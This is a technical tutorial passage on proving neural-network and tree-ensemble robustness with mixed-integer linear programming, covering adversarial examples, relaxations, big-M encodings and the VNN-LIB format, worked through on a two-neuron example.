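# Verifying neural networks and other classifiers with mixed-integer linear programming

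## What verification by global optimisation does

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some region, or finding an input in that region for which it does not. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time cannot cover it. Global optimisation covers the whole region by expressing the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. These variables record which neurons are on. A general-purpose solver then looks for the worst input in the region and proves that no other is worse. The same method works for decision trees and several other kinds of classifier.

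Researchers first encoded classifiers as MILPs between 2015 and 2017, and they now mostly use such encodings alongside faster, more specialised techniques. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of the field's annual contest. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on quick bounding formulas that run on graphics processors, but its developers still use a MILP formulation for smaller networks.

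### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input, such as the pixel values of an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Typically it computes a score for every class and picks the highest. A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Many networks then convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a verifier can leave it out and work with the raw scores, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*.

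The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. A negative margin means the classifier gets the input wrong. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes, so each image has nine rival classes, and the smallest of the nine margins determines whether the classifier is right.

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong although it differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right. Huchette and colleagues give an example in which the image classifier MobileNetV2 labels a photograph "siberian husky" and a slightly altered copy "wallaby". They also cite an experiment in which a few black and white stickers on a stop sign made an image classifier label it a speed limit sign.

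Verification starts with an input that the classifier gets right and allows each input value to change by at most a perturbation radius, epsilon. These limits define a region around the original input. The property to prove is that the margin is positive for every input in the region. An input in the region with a negative margin is a counterexample, which for robustness questions is the same as an adversarial example. If the minimum margin over the region is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. The solver therefore only has to determine the sign of the minimum, not its exact value.

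### A network with two neurons

The following network is small enough to check by hand, and it will serve as the worked example in later sections. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

- a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- margin = 2.5 − a1 − a2

In this example, the correct class always scores 2.5 and a rival class scores a1 + a2. At the original input, (0, 0), both neurons output zero, so the margin is 2.5. The perturbation radius is 1, so the region is the whole square. The question is whether the margin is positive everywhere in that square.

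Each of the two neurons is either on (its input is positive) or off, so there are four cases. Within each case the margin is a linear function of the inputs, and its smallest value is easy to find.

| Neurons on | Margin | Smallest value in the square |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| a1 only | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at the corner (1, 1) |
| a2 only | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5, at the corner (1, −1) |
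| Both | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5, along the edge x1 = 1 |

The minimum margin is 0.5, so the property holds. This is a complete proof by enumeration, but the method becomes impractical for larger networks because even thirty neurons have more than a billion on/off combinations. A MILP solver also splits the problem into cases, but it tries to eliminate them in large groups.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

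The usual way to look for an adversarial example is a gradient attack, of which projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard version. The attack computes how the margin responds to small changes in each input value, takes a short step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, moves the result back into the region if the step went outside, and repeats. If it reaches a negative margin, anyone can confirm the mistake by running the classifier on that input. Otherwise, the attack gives only the lowest margin it found, and the true minimum may be lower by an unknown amount.

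On the two-neuron network, an attack that starts at (−0.5, 0) never moves. Both neurons receive −0.5 and are off, so small changes to the input leave the margin at 2.5 and the gradient is zero. The same happens from any starting point inside the triangle where both neurons are off, which covers a quarter of the square. Restarting from a few random points would solve this problem here, but it is hard to say how many restarts would be enough in a network with hundreds of inputs and neurons.

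Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, looked for the input that most strongly activates a given hidden neuron. Their preliminary gradient method often failed to find any input that raised the neuron's output above zero. A MILP solver found the provably best input for each neuron within a second, though the network had only 24 hidden neurons.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much an attack misses by comparing PGD with a MILP verifier on classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For some of these networks the verifier settled every test image, which gave the exact share of images with a counterexample. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.1, PGD found counterexamples for 4.11% of the images on one network, while the true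 figure was 4.38%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand a radius of 0.4, PGD's figure was 39.22% and the true figure was 48.98%, so the attack missed nearly one image in ten. PGD was most likely to miss when the nearest counterexample lay close to the edge of the permitted region.

Stronger attacks have appeared since then, but a network can still resist a strong attack and violate the property, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoundnessBench*. They chose counterexamples in advance and trained each network to misclassify those inputs while resisting attack everywhere else. They kept the negative margins small because they found that large ones made the counterexamples easier for an attack to find, and afterwards they discarded any that a stronger attack could locate. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Because these networks are artificial,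 they are little evidence of how often ordinary networks hide similar counterexamples.

If a proof shows that the margin is at least 0.2 throughout the region, the classifier makes no mistake there, whether the true minimum is 0.2 or 0.7. A global optimiser tightens both this kind of lower bound on the minimum margin and the upper bound that an attack provides, until the two meet or the sign of the minimum is clear.

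Gradient search and a MILP solver can also take turns. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) presents Sherlock, a tool that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output. To find the upper limit, Sherlock climbs by gradient steps, which take relatively little computation, until it can get no higher. It then uses a MILP solver to determine whether any input in the region gives an output that is higher by at least a small tolerance. If there is one, the climb resumes from that input. If the solver proves that there is none, that proof alone guarantees that the value reached plus the tolerance is a valid upper limit. The process has to end because every round raises the value by at least the tolerance.

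### Linear programs, binary variables and branching

A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising a linear function under linear constraints, with variables that may take any real value. The last row of the table above is an example: minimise 2.5 − 2·x1 while x1 and x2 stay between −1 and 1 and both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least zero. The points that satisfy such constraints form a convex shape with flat sides. On such a shape, any local minimum of a linear function is also a global minimum, so a solution that no small move improves is the best one. Solvers handle even large LPs efficiently.

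A ReLU does not fit into an LP, because its graph has a bend in it. Linear constraints on real variables can enclose the bent line but cannot describe it exactly. A mixed-integer linear program gets round this by requiring some of the variables to be whole numbers. In the notation of Dutta and colleagues, it has the form

maximise aᵀx + bᵀw subject to Ax + Bw ≤ c,

where the entries of x are real numbers and those of w are integers. (Minimising is the same problem with the signs reversed.) For a ReLU network each entry of w is a binary variable that belongs to one neuron. The constraints force the neuron's output to equal its input when the variable has the value for "on", and to equal zero when it has the value for "off". Fix every binary variable and an ordinary LP remains, which in the example is one row of the table. The difficulty lies in the number of ways to fix them, and in the worst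 case the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially.

Solvers start by dropping the whole-number requirement. The resulting linear program, called the LP relaxation, lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, so a variable that marks a neuron as on or off could equal 0.75. Every solution of the original problem is still a solution of the relaxation, along with many others, so the relaxed minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum. It is therefore a proved lower bound, and finding it takes little computation.

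The relaxed bound may still be too low to be useful. Under the standard encoding of the two-neuron network, the relaxed minimum is −0.5. The solver reaches it at the input (1, 0), where each neuron receives 1 and should output 1, but the relaxation permits an output of 1.5 with both binary variables at 0.75. The true minimum is 0.5, so the integrality gap, the distance between the true optimum and the relaxed one, is 1. A bound of −0.5 does not prove the property, but it does not refute it either, because the real network's margin at (1, 0) is 0.5.

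Branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig proposed in 1960 for optimisation problems unrelated to classifiers, closes the gap. The solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value in the relaxed solution and splits the problem in two, with the variable set to 0 in one part and 1 in the other. It solves the relaxation of each part and keeps splitting where necessary. The solver discards a part, along with all the on/off combinations inside it, when the part's bound shows that nothing in it can beat the best solution so far or that the margin is positive throughout. The search ends when nothing remains to split. A later section describes it step by step.

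### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A correct MILP encoding solved by branch and bound in exact arithmetic is both sound and complete.

Incomplete verifiers trade completeness for speed. They use an outer approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce over the region and usually some that it cannot. If the margin is positive everywhere in that set, the property holds. If not, the verifier cannot decide, because the outputs that violate the property may be ones the network never produces. The LP relaxation on its own is an incomplete verifier, and it leaves a true property of the two-neuron network undecided.

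Incomplete verifiers can certify much less robustness than a network has. Tjeng and colleagues computed the minimum adversarial distortion, the distance from an input to its nearest counterexample, for small networks that classify digits. They compared it with the best lower bounds that incomplete verifiers could certify at the time. When they measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, the certified value was less than half the true one, so a network that withstood every change up to 0.1 would have been certified only to about 0.05. These networks were trained without regard to the verifier, which is the unfavourable case for incomplete methods. Complete and incomplete methods have since largely merged. For example, α,β-CROWN computes bounds as an incomplete verifier does, then branches to tighten them.

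A complete verifier is guaranteed to give an answer only if it has enough time. If it reaches its time limit first, it has neither proved the property nor found a counterexample. It is then no better than an incomplete verifier, although a longer limit may still produce an answer.

A sound method can still give wrong answers if its implementation is faulty. Zhou and colleagues ran leading verifiers on their hidden counterexamples and found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A wrong "proved" is harder to catch than a wrong counterexample, because a counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but a bare claim of proof can't be checked that way. VNN-COMP penalises wrong answers heavily, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

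### The first encodings

The earliest of these encodings was for decision trees. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, were concerned with security, particularly spammers who look for the smallest change that gets a message past a filter. Many practical classifiers add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. The sum changes in jumps, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Their MILP (a later section explains the encoding) finds the nearest input that changes the classifier's decision. They tested it on 100 images of the digits 2 and 6. The tree ensembles had test errors of 0.25% or less, but were the easiest of the seven models to fool under all four measures of distance. This ranking is slightly uncertain because the distances for two of the other models, a neural network and a support vector machine, came from gradient and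 other heuristic searches and may be too large. Kantchelian and colleagues then retrained the boosted trees on more than 11 million evading inputs. The search took much longer on the retrained model, and was still running after a day on a six-core machine.

The network encodings followed in 2017, within a few months of one another and for different purposes. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, were thinking of self-driving cars with noisy sensors. They computed the largest total disturbance that a classifier tolerates across all the inputs it classifies with confidence, which gave sensor designers a limit to work to. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, asked a question from software checking, whether a system can ever reach a given bad state. They tested a controller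 with 48 hidden neurons that balances a pole on a moving cart, and in under a second the solver found a state near the left end of the track in which the controller pushed the cart the wrong way. Dutta and colleagues also studied controllers, and proved that the output of one with 500 hidden neurons stays between about −2.69 and 3.00 over its whole operating range. Fischetti and Jo came from mathematical optimisation and wanted to see what a standard solver could do. The solver found changes to two or three pixels that made a network misread a digit, but on somewhat larger networks it needed an hour or more. Tjeng and colleagues wanted to evaluate defences against adversarial examples, as several such defences had looked sound until someone devised a better attack. With tighter constraints and more careful bounds on each neuron, they verified properties of a network with more than 100,000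 ReLUs, most of which were always on or always off within the small region around each image.

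## Stating the property to be proved

A MILP solver accepts only an objective and a list of constraints. To ask it whether a classifier withstands small changes to an image, someone has to write down in linear terms which inputs count as small changes and which scores count as a failure. (The next section deals with the constraints for the network itself.)

Tjeng and colleagues state that a MILP can handle a region only if it is a polyhedron, meaning the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, or a union of polyhedra. The property must consist of linear statements about the scores, joined by "and" or "or". The solver receives the negation of the property as a constraint and searches the region for an input that satisfies it, which would be a counterexample.

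### A fixed radius or the nearest counterexample

Robustness questions usually take one of two forms. One fixes the perturbation radius and minimises the margin. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one, and j numbers the input values, the problem is:

minimise (score of the correct class − score of the rival class)
subject to |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every j, and the network's constraints.

On the two-neuron network, with (0, 0) as the original input and a radius r, the rival's score a1 + a2 is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 if one neuron is on, 2·x1 if both are, and 0 if neither is. None of these can exceed 2r, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 2r, and it equals 2.5 − 2r at the corner (r, r). At radius 1 the minimum margin is 0.5, which matches the value found earlier by going through the four cases.

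The other form makes the radius a variable and looks for the nearest mistake:

minimise ε
subject to |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every j, the network's constraints, and rival score ≥ correct score.

Its answer is the minimum adversarial distortion. In the example, 2.5 − 2r falls to zero at r = 1.25, so the minimum distortion is 1.25 if the inputs can go beyond 1. If the inputs must stay between −1 and 1, no counterexample exists, so this second problem has no solution.

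At a distance of exactly 1.25, the two scores tie. MILP constraints cannot express "strictly greater than", so whoever writes the problem has to decide how to treat ties. The formulation above treats them as mistakes.

A solver for the fixed-radius problem can also find the minimum distortion by binary search. In the example, radius 1 passes and radius 2 fails, so the minimum distortion lies between them. Radius 1.5 fails with a margin of −0.5, 1.25 fails with a tie, and 1.125 passes. Each further test halves the remaining interval.

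A fixed radius is the natural choice when the application supplies one, such as the known error of a sensor. The fixed-radius problem also tends to be easier to solve, because within a small region many neurons are always on or always off and need no binary variable. The minimum-distortion problem has to start from a region large enough to contain a counterexample, but solving it answers the fixed-radius question for every radius. If the solver runs out of time, its lower bound on the distance still rules out any closer counterexample.

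### Distances as constraints

Both problems above measure distance by the largest change to any single input value, called the l∞ norm. The l1 and l2 norms are also common. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change in a few pixels. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. None of the three norms needs extra binary variables.

| Norm | Minimum-distortion problem | Kind of solver |
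|---|---|---|
| l∞ | Minimise ε, with ε ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and ε ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every j | MILP |
| l1 | Minimise δ₁ + … + δₙ, with δⱼ ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and δⱼ ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every j | MILP |
| l2 | Minimise the sum of (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)² | Mixed-integer quadratic |

The l1 version works because the solver lowers each δⱼ until it equals the absolute change in that input. For a fixed radius, the sum of the δⱼ becomes a constraint instead of the objective. The l2 norm involves squares, so it requires a solver that accepts quadratic terms. A linear alternative is to prove the property for the l∞ region of the same radius, which contains the l2 region. If that proof fails, the property may still hold for the l2 region.

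In the example, all three norms give a distance of 1.25 because the scores tie at (1.25, 0), where only one input has changed. In general, the norms give different distances and different nearest counterexamples.

The altered input must also be a possible input. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, this adds the constraints 0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1. Newer verifiers still use these constraints. For instance, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends Tjeng and colleagues' encoding to check the regions around several images together.

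### Several rival classes and a whole test set

The simplest way to check all nine margins of a digit classifier is to solve nine minimization problems, one per rival class. Each has a linear objective, they can run in parallel, and a single negative minimum disproves robustness. Proving robustness, however, takes nine separate searches through the same network.

Tjeng and colleagues instead pose one problem in which the correct score must fall below the highest rival score. Taking the highest of several scores is not a linear operation, so this adds a binary variable for each rival that could be highest. Bounds on the scores rule out many rivals beforehand. On one digit classifier, this removed between six and seven of the nine rivals on average.

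A targeted property rules out only the misclassifications that matter to the designer. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a designer who can tolerate a dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck.

Researchers assess a classifier as a whole by repeating the fixed-radius problem for every image in a test set. The adversarial error is the share of images for which the classifier assigns the wrong class to some input in the region. It includes images that the classifier gets wrong without any change, so at radius zero it equals the ordinary test error. Each counterexample raises the lower bound on the adversarial error, each proof lowers the upper bound, and the gap between them is the share of images on which the solver runs out of time. The adversarial error covers only the regions around the test images, and a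 new image may lie outside all of them.

### Largest regions: the power-system study

Minimum distortion also shows over what range of conditions a classifier is certain to give the same answer, which operators of equipment may find more useful than robustness. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, studied this range for networks that judge whether an electricity grid is operating safely. In their smallest case, a standard test grid with nine junctions, "safe" meant that the grid would stay within its limits even if any one of six transmission lines failed. The network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons. Its four inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, were the outputs of two generators, the demand at one junction and the output of a wind farm. It classified 98.3% of test cases correctly, and a second version with 80% of its weights set to zero classified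 97.8% correctly.

A conventional grid model supplied the true answers for comparison. The grid is unsafe when all four inputs are at their maximum, and it stays unsafe as long as no input falls by more than 53.7% of its range. The region that the networks provably labelled unsafe was smaller, partly because the solver had found counterexamples that could not occur in a real grid. Supply must equal demand, and a third generator, which is not among the inputs, makes up the difference. That generator's limits give two more linear constraints on the inputs. Adding them brought the provable region closer to the true one.

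The same study maximised the wind output that each network would still classify as safe. For this problem, the solver searches for one suitable input instead of checking that a property holds for all inputs. The true limit was 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity. Without the power-balance constraints, the maximums for the two networks were 97.4% and 99.1%, from solutions in which the wind farm ran with no demand to meet. With the constraints, they were 90.3% and 89.0%.

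Around the point where all inputs are at their minimum, the version of the network with fewer weights labelled a slightly larger region safe than the true 31.7%, so that region included some unsafe operating points. Proving that the network classifies every point in a region as safe does not prove that those points are safe, and only the comparison with the grid model exposed the error.

Robustness tests in this setting have a similar complication, because a small change in the inputs can take the grid across the real boundary between safe and unsafe, in which case the network should change its answer. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore checked every apparent counterexample against the grid model. They added 1,152 genuine ones from the training data to the training set and retrained the second network, and its test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

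On a larger grid with 162 junctions, the solver had not found an answer after 50 minutes for a network of four layers with 100 neurons each. With 80% of the weights removed, it took 22 seconds. Power-system networks have since become a standard test for verifiers. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes some with up to 402 inputs and 680,000 parameters.

### Letting only some inputs move

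The radius can differ between inputs. Setting it to zero for some inputs fixes their values. If the class then cannot change however the other inputs vary within their radii, the fixed inputs are enough to explain the classification.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) illustrates the procedure on a tumour classifier with nine inputs and a radius of 0.6. The verifier tests the inputs in order. It lets input 1 vary and proves that the class stays the same, so input 1 remains free in later tests. Inputs 2 to 5 pass in the same way. Freeing input 6 as well produces a counterexample, so input 6 stays fixed and joins the explanation. The verifier runs out of time on input 7.

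Earlier methods treated a timeout like a counterexample, which here gives an explanation of inputs 6, 7 and 9 (input 9 also timed out). De Palma and colleagues label input 7 "unknown" and still allow it to vary. The verifier then finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The resulting explanation separates the inputs shown to matter (6, 8 and 9) from input 7, whose role is unresolved. This matters for large networks, where timeouts are common. On an image classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, the older explanation covered much of the image, while the pixels with actual counterexamples formed a small group that suggested a recognisable change from one digit to another. The verifier uses branch and bound with fast bounding formulas, but a MILP could express the same queries.

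### Properties that compare two inputs

Some requirements concern pairs of inputs, neither of which is known in advance. A fairness property might require that two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. A monotonicity property might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. The MILP for either property needs variables for both applicants and a full copy of the network for each. Linear constraints then link the two inputs, for example by making them equal everywhere except in the protected attribute.

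The second copy doubles the number of binary variables, which squares the number of on/off combinations, from 4 to 16 for the two-neuron network. The bounds are also looser than in a local problem, because both inputs can range over the whole input space, where few neurons are always on or always off.

Global robustness is the best-studied property of this kind. It extends the local question from one image to all possible inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen consider only inputs that the network classifies with at least a given confidence, which they define as the margin over the strongest rival class. They point out that without this restriction, every classifier with more than one class would fail, because some inputs lie so close to a decision boundary that a small change alters their class. The task is to find the lowest confidence threshold above which the perturbation never changes the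 class.

In the two-neuron network, changing each input by at most 0.1 moves the margin by at most 0.2. Any input with a margin above 0.2 therefore keeps its class. The threshold cannot be lower if inputs may exceed 1, because (1.15, 0) has a margin of exactly 0.2 and changing it to (1.25, 0) produces a tie.

A solver can exploit the similarities between two copies of the same network. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, add constraints that link the copies and relax parts of the problem to make it smaller. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen derive similar constraints from the perturbation, and run attacks first to give the solver a good starting point. Their verifier, VHAGaR, was about 79 times faster than the same MILP without these additions. In one test, the perturbation blackened a 3×3 square in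 the middle of a digit, and the task was to find the highest confidence with which the network could classify an image as a 2 and still classify the perturbed image as a 3. VHAGaR found this threshold exactly within three hours. The plain MILP still had a gap of 10.1 between its bounds, and methods based on sampling inputs estimated the threshold at about a third of its true value.

### Writing the property in VNN-LIB

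Most verifiers read properties in a common text format, VNN-LIB, and the network from a separate file in the ONNX format. Apart from a line with the version number, the property of the two-neuron network looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
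(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

Y[0] is the score of the correct class and Y[1] is the rival's. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the last line requires the correct class to lose or tie. A result of "unsatisfiable" therefore means that the property holds, and "satisfiable" means that it fails. With nine rivals, the last line would join nine such comparisons with "or", because losing to or tying with any one of them is a failure.

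VNN-LIB 1.0 had no precise grammar, and developers implemented incompatible versions of it. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that users had to merge two copies of the network into one file to compare two inputs. The verifier then could not detect that the copies were identical and reuse its bounds, and the file it checked was no longer the one in use.

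*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the replacement in December 2025. A file can now declare several networks and mark one as "equal-to" another, which suits monotonicity and global robustness. It can also mark one as "isomorphic-to" another, meaning that they have the same structure but different weights, for example to check that a retrained network behaves as before. Properties can also refer to hidden neurons. The number type is explicit, and "real" in the example lets the verifier treat the arithmetic as exact, although the deployed network rounds its results.

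Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a 2.0 version, and four in the extended track existed only in 2.0, including one on monotonicity and one that compares networks of the same structure. The format now also permits products of variables, which a MILP cannot express directly, so not every valid VNN-LIB file can be encoded directly as a MILP.

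### Images that look the same to a person

People usually want an image classifier to assign the same class to two pictures that look the same to a person, but no one has a formula for "looks the same". The l∞ region is a poor substitute, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values greatly while hardly changing how the picture looks.

The region doesn't have to be a box, since any union of polyhedra will do. If it consists of several pieces, the solver can take them one at a time or use binary variables to choose among them. Changing the brightness by adding the same amount b to every pixel takes one extra variable, at least until pixels reach 0 or 1. Tjeng and colleagues mention filters such as blurring, where each new pixel is a linear function of the filter's weights. Rotation is harder because pixel values do not vary linearly with the angle. Polyhedra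 can enclose the rotated images, and a proof for the enclosure covers them all, but a counterexample may be an image that no rotation produces.

This extends the method to any change that someone can describe mathematically. It doesn't supply the description, and Tjeng and colleagues leave open the problem of choosing perturbations that preserve appearance. Global robustness has the same difficulty with the original input, since nobody has a formal description of the images people find meaningful. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore include every possible input. Their guarantees cover all meaningful images, but the input that sets the confidence threshold may be noise that the classifier would never receive in use.

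## Encoding a ReLU network with binary variables

Once the region and the property are linear constraints, only the network is left to encode. Each neuron's weighted sum z is already given by a linear equation, so the main task for a ReLU network is to express y = max(0, z) with linear constraints and a binary variable.

### One neuron in four inequalities

Let z be the weighted sum that enters the neuron and y the neuron's output. Suppose that z lies between l and u for every input in the region, with l negative and u positive. (The next section explains how to find l and u.) Let d be a binary variable that equals 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The encoding is:

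- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·d
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first gives y = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which always holds because z ≥ l.

If d = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second gives y = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes z ≤ u, which already holds. In both cases y = max(0, z).

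The constraints therefore allow only correct outputs. They also allow every correct output, because setting d to 0 when z is negative and to 1 when z is positive makes the true output satisfy all four inequalities. (At z = 0, either value of d works.) Gokavarapu (2025) proves both directions in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* and extends them to a whole network by applying them to each neuron in turn.

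If the constraints allowed outputs that the network cannot produce, the solver might return a false counterexample. If they excluded outputs that the network does produce, the solver could miss a real counterexample and report a false property as proved.

These are called big-M constraints because M is the traditional name for a constant large enough to switch off an inequality. Here the constants are −l and u. Several stronger formulations exist, but big-M is still the most widely used one for ReLU networks, according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026). Some papers write it differently. For example, *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) splits z into a positive part y and a negative part s, so that z = y − s, and uses the binary variable to force either y or s to zero. Replacing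 s with y − z gives the four inequalities above.

A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and y = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. In the two-neuron network, both neurons are always on if the region shrinks to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 then both lie between 0 and 1.5. The margin is therefore 2.5 − 2·x1 throughout the region, and an ordinary LP finds its minimum.

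### The two-neuron network as a MILP

Over the full square, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −2 to 2, so l = −2 and u = 2 for each neuron. The complete problem is:

```
minimise    2.5 − a1 − a2

subject to  −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1              −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
            z1 = x1 + x2             z2 = x1 − x2
            a1 ≥ 0                   a2 ≥ 0
            a1 ≥ z1                  a2 ≥ z2
            a1 ≤ 2·d1                a2 ≤ 2·d2
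            a1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − d1)     a2 ≤ z2 + 2·(1 − d2)
            d1 = 0 or 1              d2 = 0 or 1
```

Fixing d1 and d2 reduces this MILP to one of the four linear programs in the first section's table, so the MILP's minimum is the true minimum margin, 0.5.

Each additional ReLU adds one equation, four inequalities and at most one binary variable. The MILP therefore grows linearly with the total number of neurons and weights, even though the number of on/off combinations grows exponentially.

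### The triangle that the relaxation allows

In the LP relaxation, d can take any value from 0 to 1. It is then possible to eliminate d and see which pairs of z and y remain. For a neuron in the example, a ≤ 2·d means that d is at least a/2. Putting that into the last inequality gives a ≤ z + 2 − a, or

a ≤ z/2 + 1.

In general, the upper limit is y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), a straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses a triangle:

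```
output
2.0                                  #
1.5                          X...#
1.0                  ........#
0.5          ............#
0.0  #################
     -2      -1      0       1       2    input z

#  true output of the neuron
.  other points that the relaxation allows
X  the relaxed solution, (1, 1.5)
```

Adding the upper limits for the two neurons gives the relaxed minimum margin. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the sum a1 + a2 is at most x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The margin can therefore fall to 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, the relaxed minimum from the first section. At the solver's solution, (1, 0), both neurons are at the point marked X, where the output is 1.5 instead of 1.

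The relaxed margin is also −0.5 everywhere else on the edge x1 = 1, though the error is divided differently between the two neurons. At the corner (1, 1), the relaxation gives a1 its correct value of 2 but allows a2 to be 1 when it should be 0.

Given only l and u, the triangle is the best convex enclosure of the bent line. But it leaves out the individual inputs that make up z, and Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) show in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* that this can make the relaxation arbitrarily weak. Their example is a neuron that adds up inputs between −1 and 1. With two inputs, this is the first neuron of the example network. At the corner (1, −1) its output is 0, but the triangle allows 1. With an even number n of inputs that alternate between 1 and −1, the output is still 0, but the triangle allows n/2. Inequalities that refer to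 the individual inputs can remove this error, and a later section derives them.

### Choosing the constants

The values −2 and 2 in the example are the exact limits of each neuron's input. Some encodings instead use a single constant M for both sides, so that l = −M and u = M. The example shows what happens when M is too small or too large:

| M | Minimum of the LP relaxation | Minimum of the MILP |
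|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 (wrong) |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −8.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | −998.5 | 0.5 |

With M = 0.5, the constraints have no solution when z1 or z2 lies outside [−0.5, 0.5]. This removes most of the square, including every input where the margin is lowest. The solver gives no warning, because it treats the removed inputs as infeasible. If the correct class scored 1.5 instead of 2.5, the true minimum margin would be −0.5, but this MILP would report 0.5 and appear to prove a false property.

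A constant M that is too large leaves the MILP correct but weakens its relaxation. In the example, the relaxed minimum is 1.5 − M for any M of at least 1. A large M also makes branching harder. Fang and Serra point out that when M is 1,000, a neuron can output 1 while its binary variable is only 0.001. If many binary variables are that close to zero, the relaxed solution is little help in choosing which one to branch on.

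Large constants cause numerical errors too, because solvers accept values very close to a whole number. If M is a million and the solver treats 0.000001 as 0, a neuron that should be off can still output 1.

Separate values of l and u help most when a neuron's range is lopsided around zero. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 5, the triangle's height at z = 0 is about 0.1, but with M = 5 on both sides it is 2.5. Three of the 2017 encodings, by Cheng, Dutta, Lomuscio and their respective colleagues, used a symmetric constant, while Fischetti and Jo used separate ones. Tjeng and colleagues tested the difference on a small convolutional digit classifier. Their verifier averaged 3.52 seconds per image with separate bounds and 4,598 seconds with a symmetric M, which also made it time out on 3% of the images. Computing bounds took 4,465 of those 4,598 seconds, and the main search slowed from 0.08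 to 133 seconds.

Many solvers also accept indicator constraints, such as "if d = 0, then y ≤ 0", so the user doesn't have to supply a constant. The 2023 paper on *PySCIPOpt-ML*, a tool for building trained models into optimisation problems, describes a similar option that splits z into a positive and a negative part and allows at most one of them to be nonzero. Avoiding a large constant also avoids magnifying small rounding errors.

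However, the relaxation then has no upper limit on y until the solver derives its own bounds or starts to branch. In the example, the relaxed margin would have no lower limit. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) warns that formulations without explicit constants tend to be very hard to solve. Such formulations are convenient when good bounds are unavailable, but a verifier usually has to compute bounds anyway and can use them directly.

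### Max-pooling and other piecewise-linear functions

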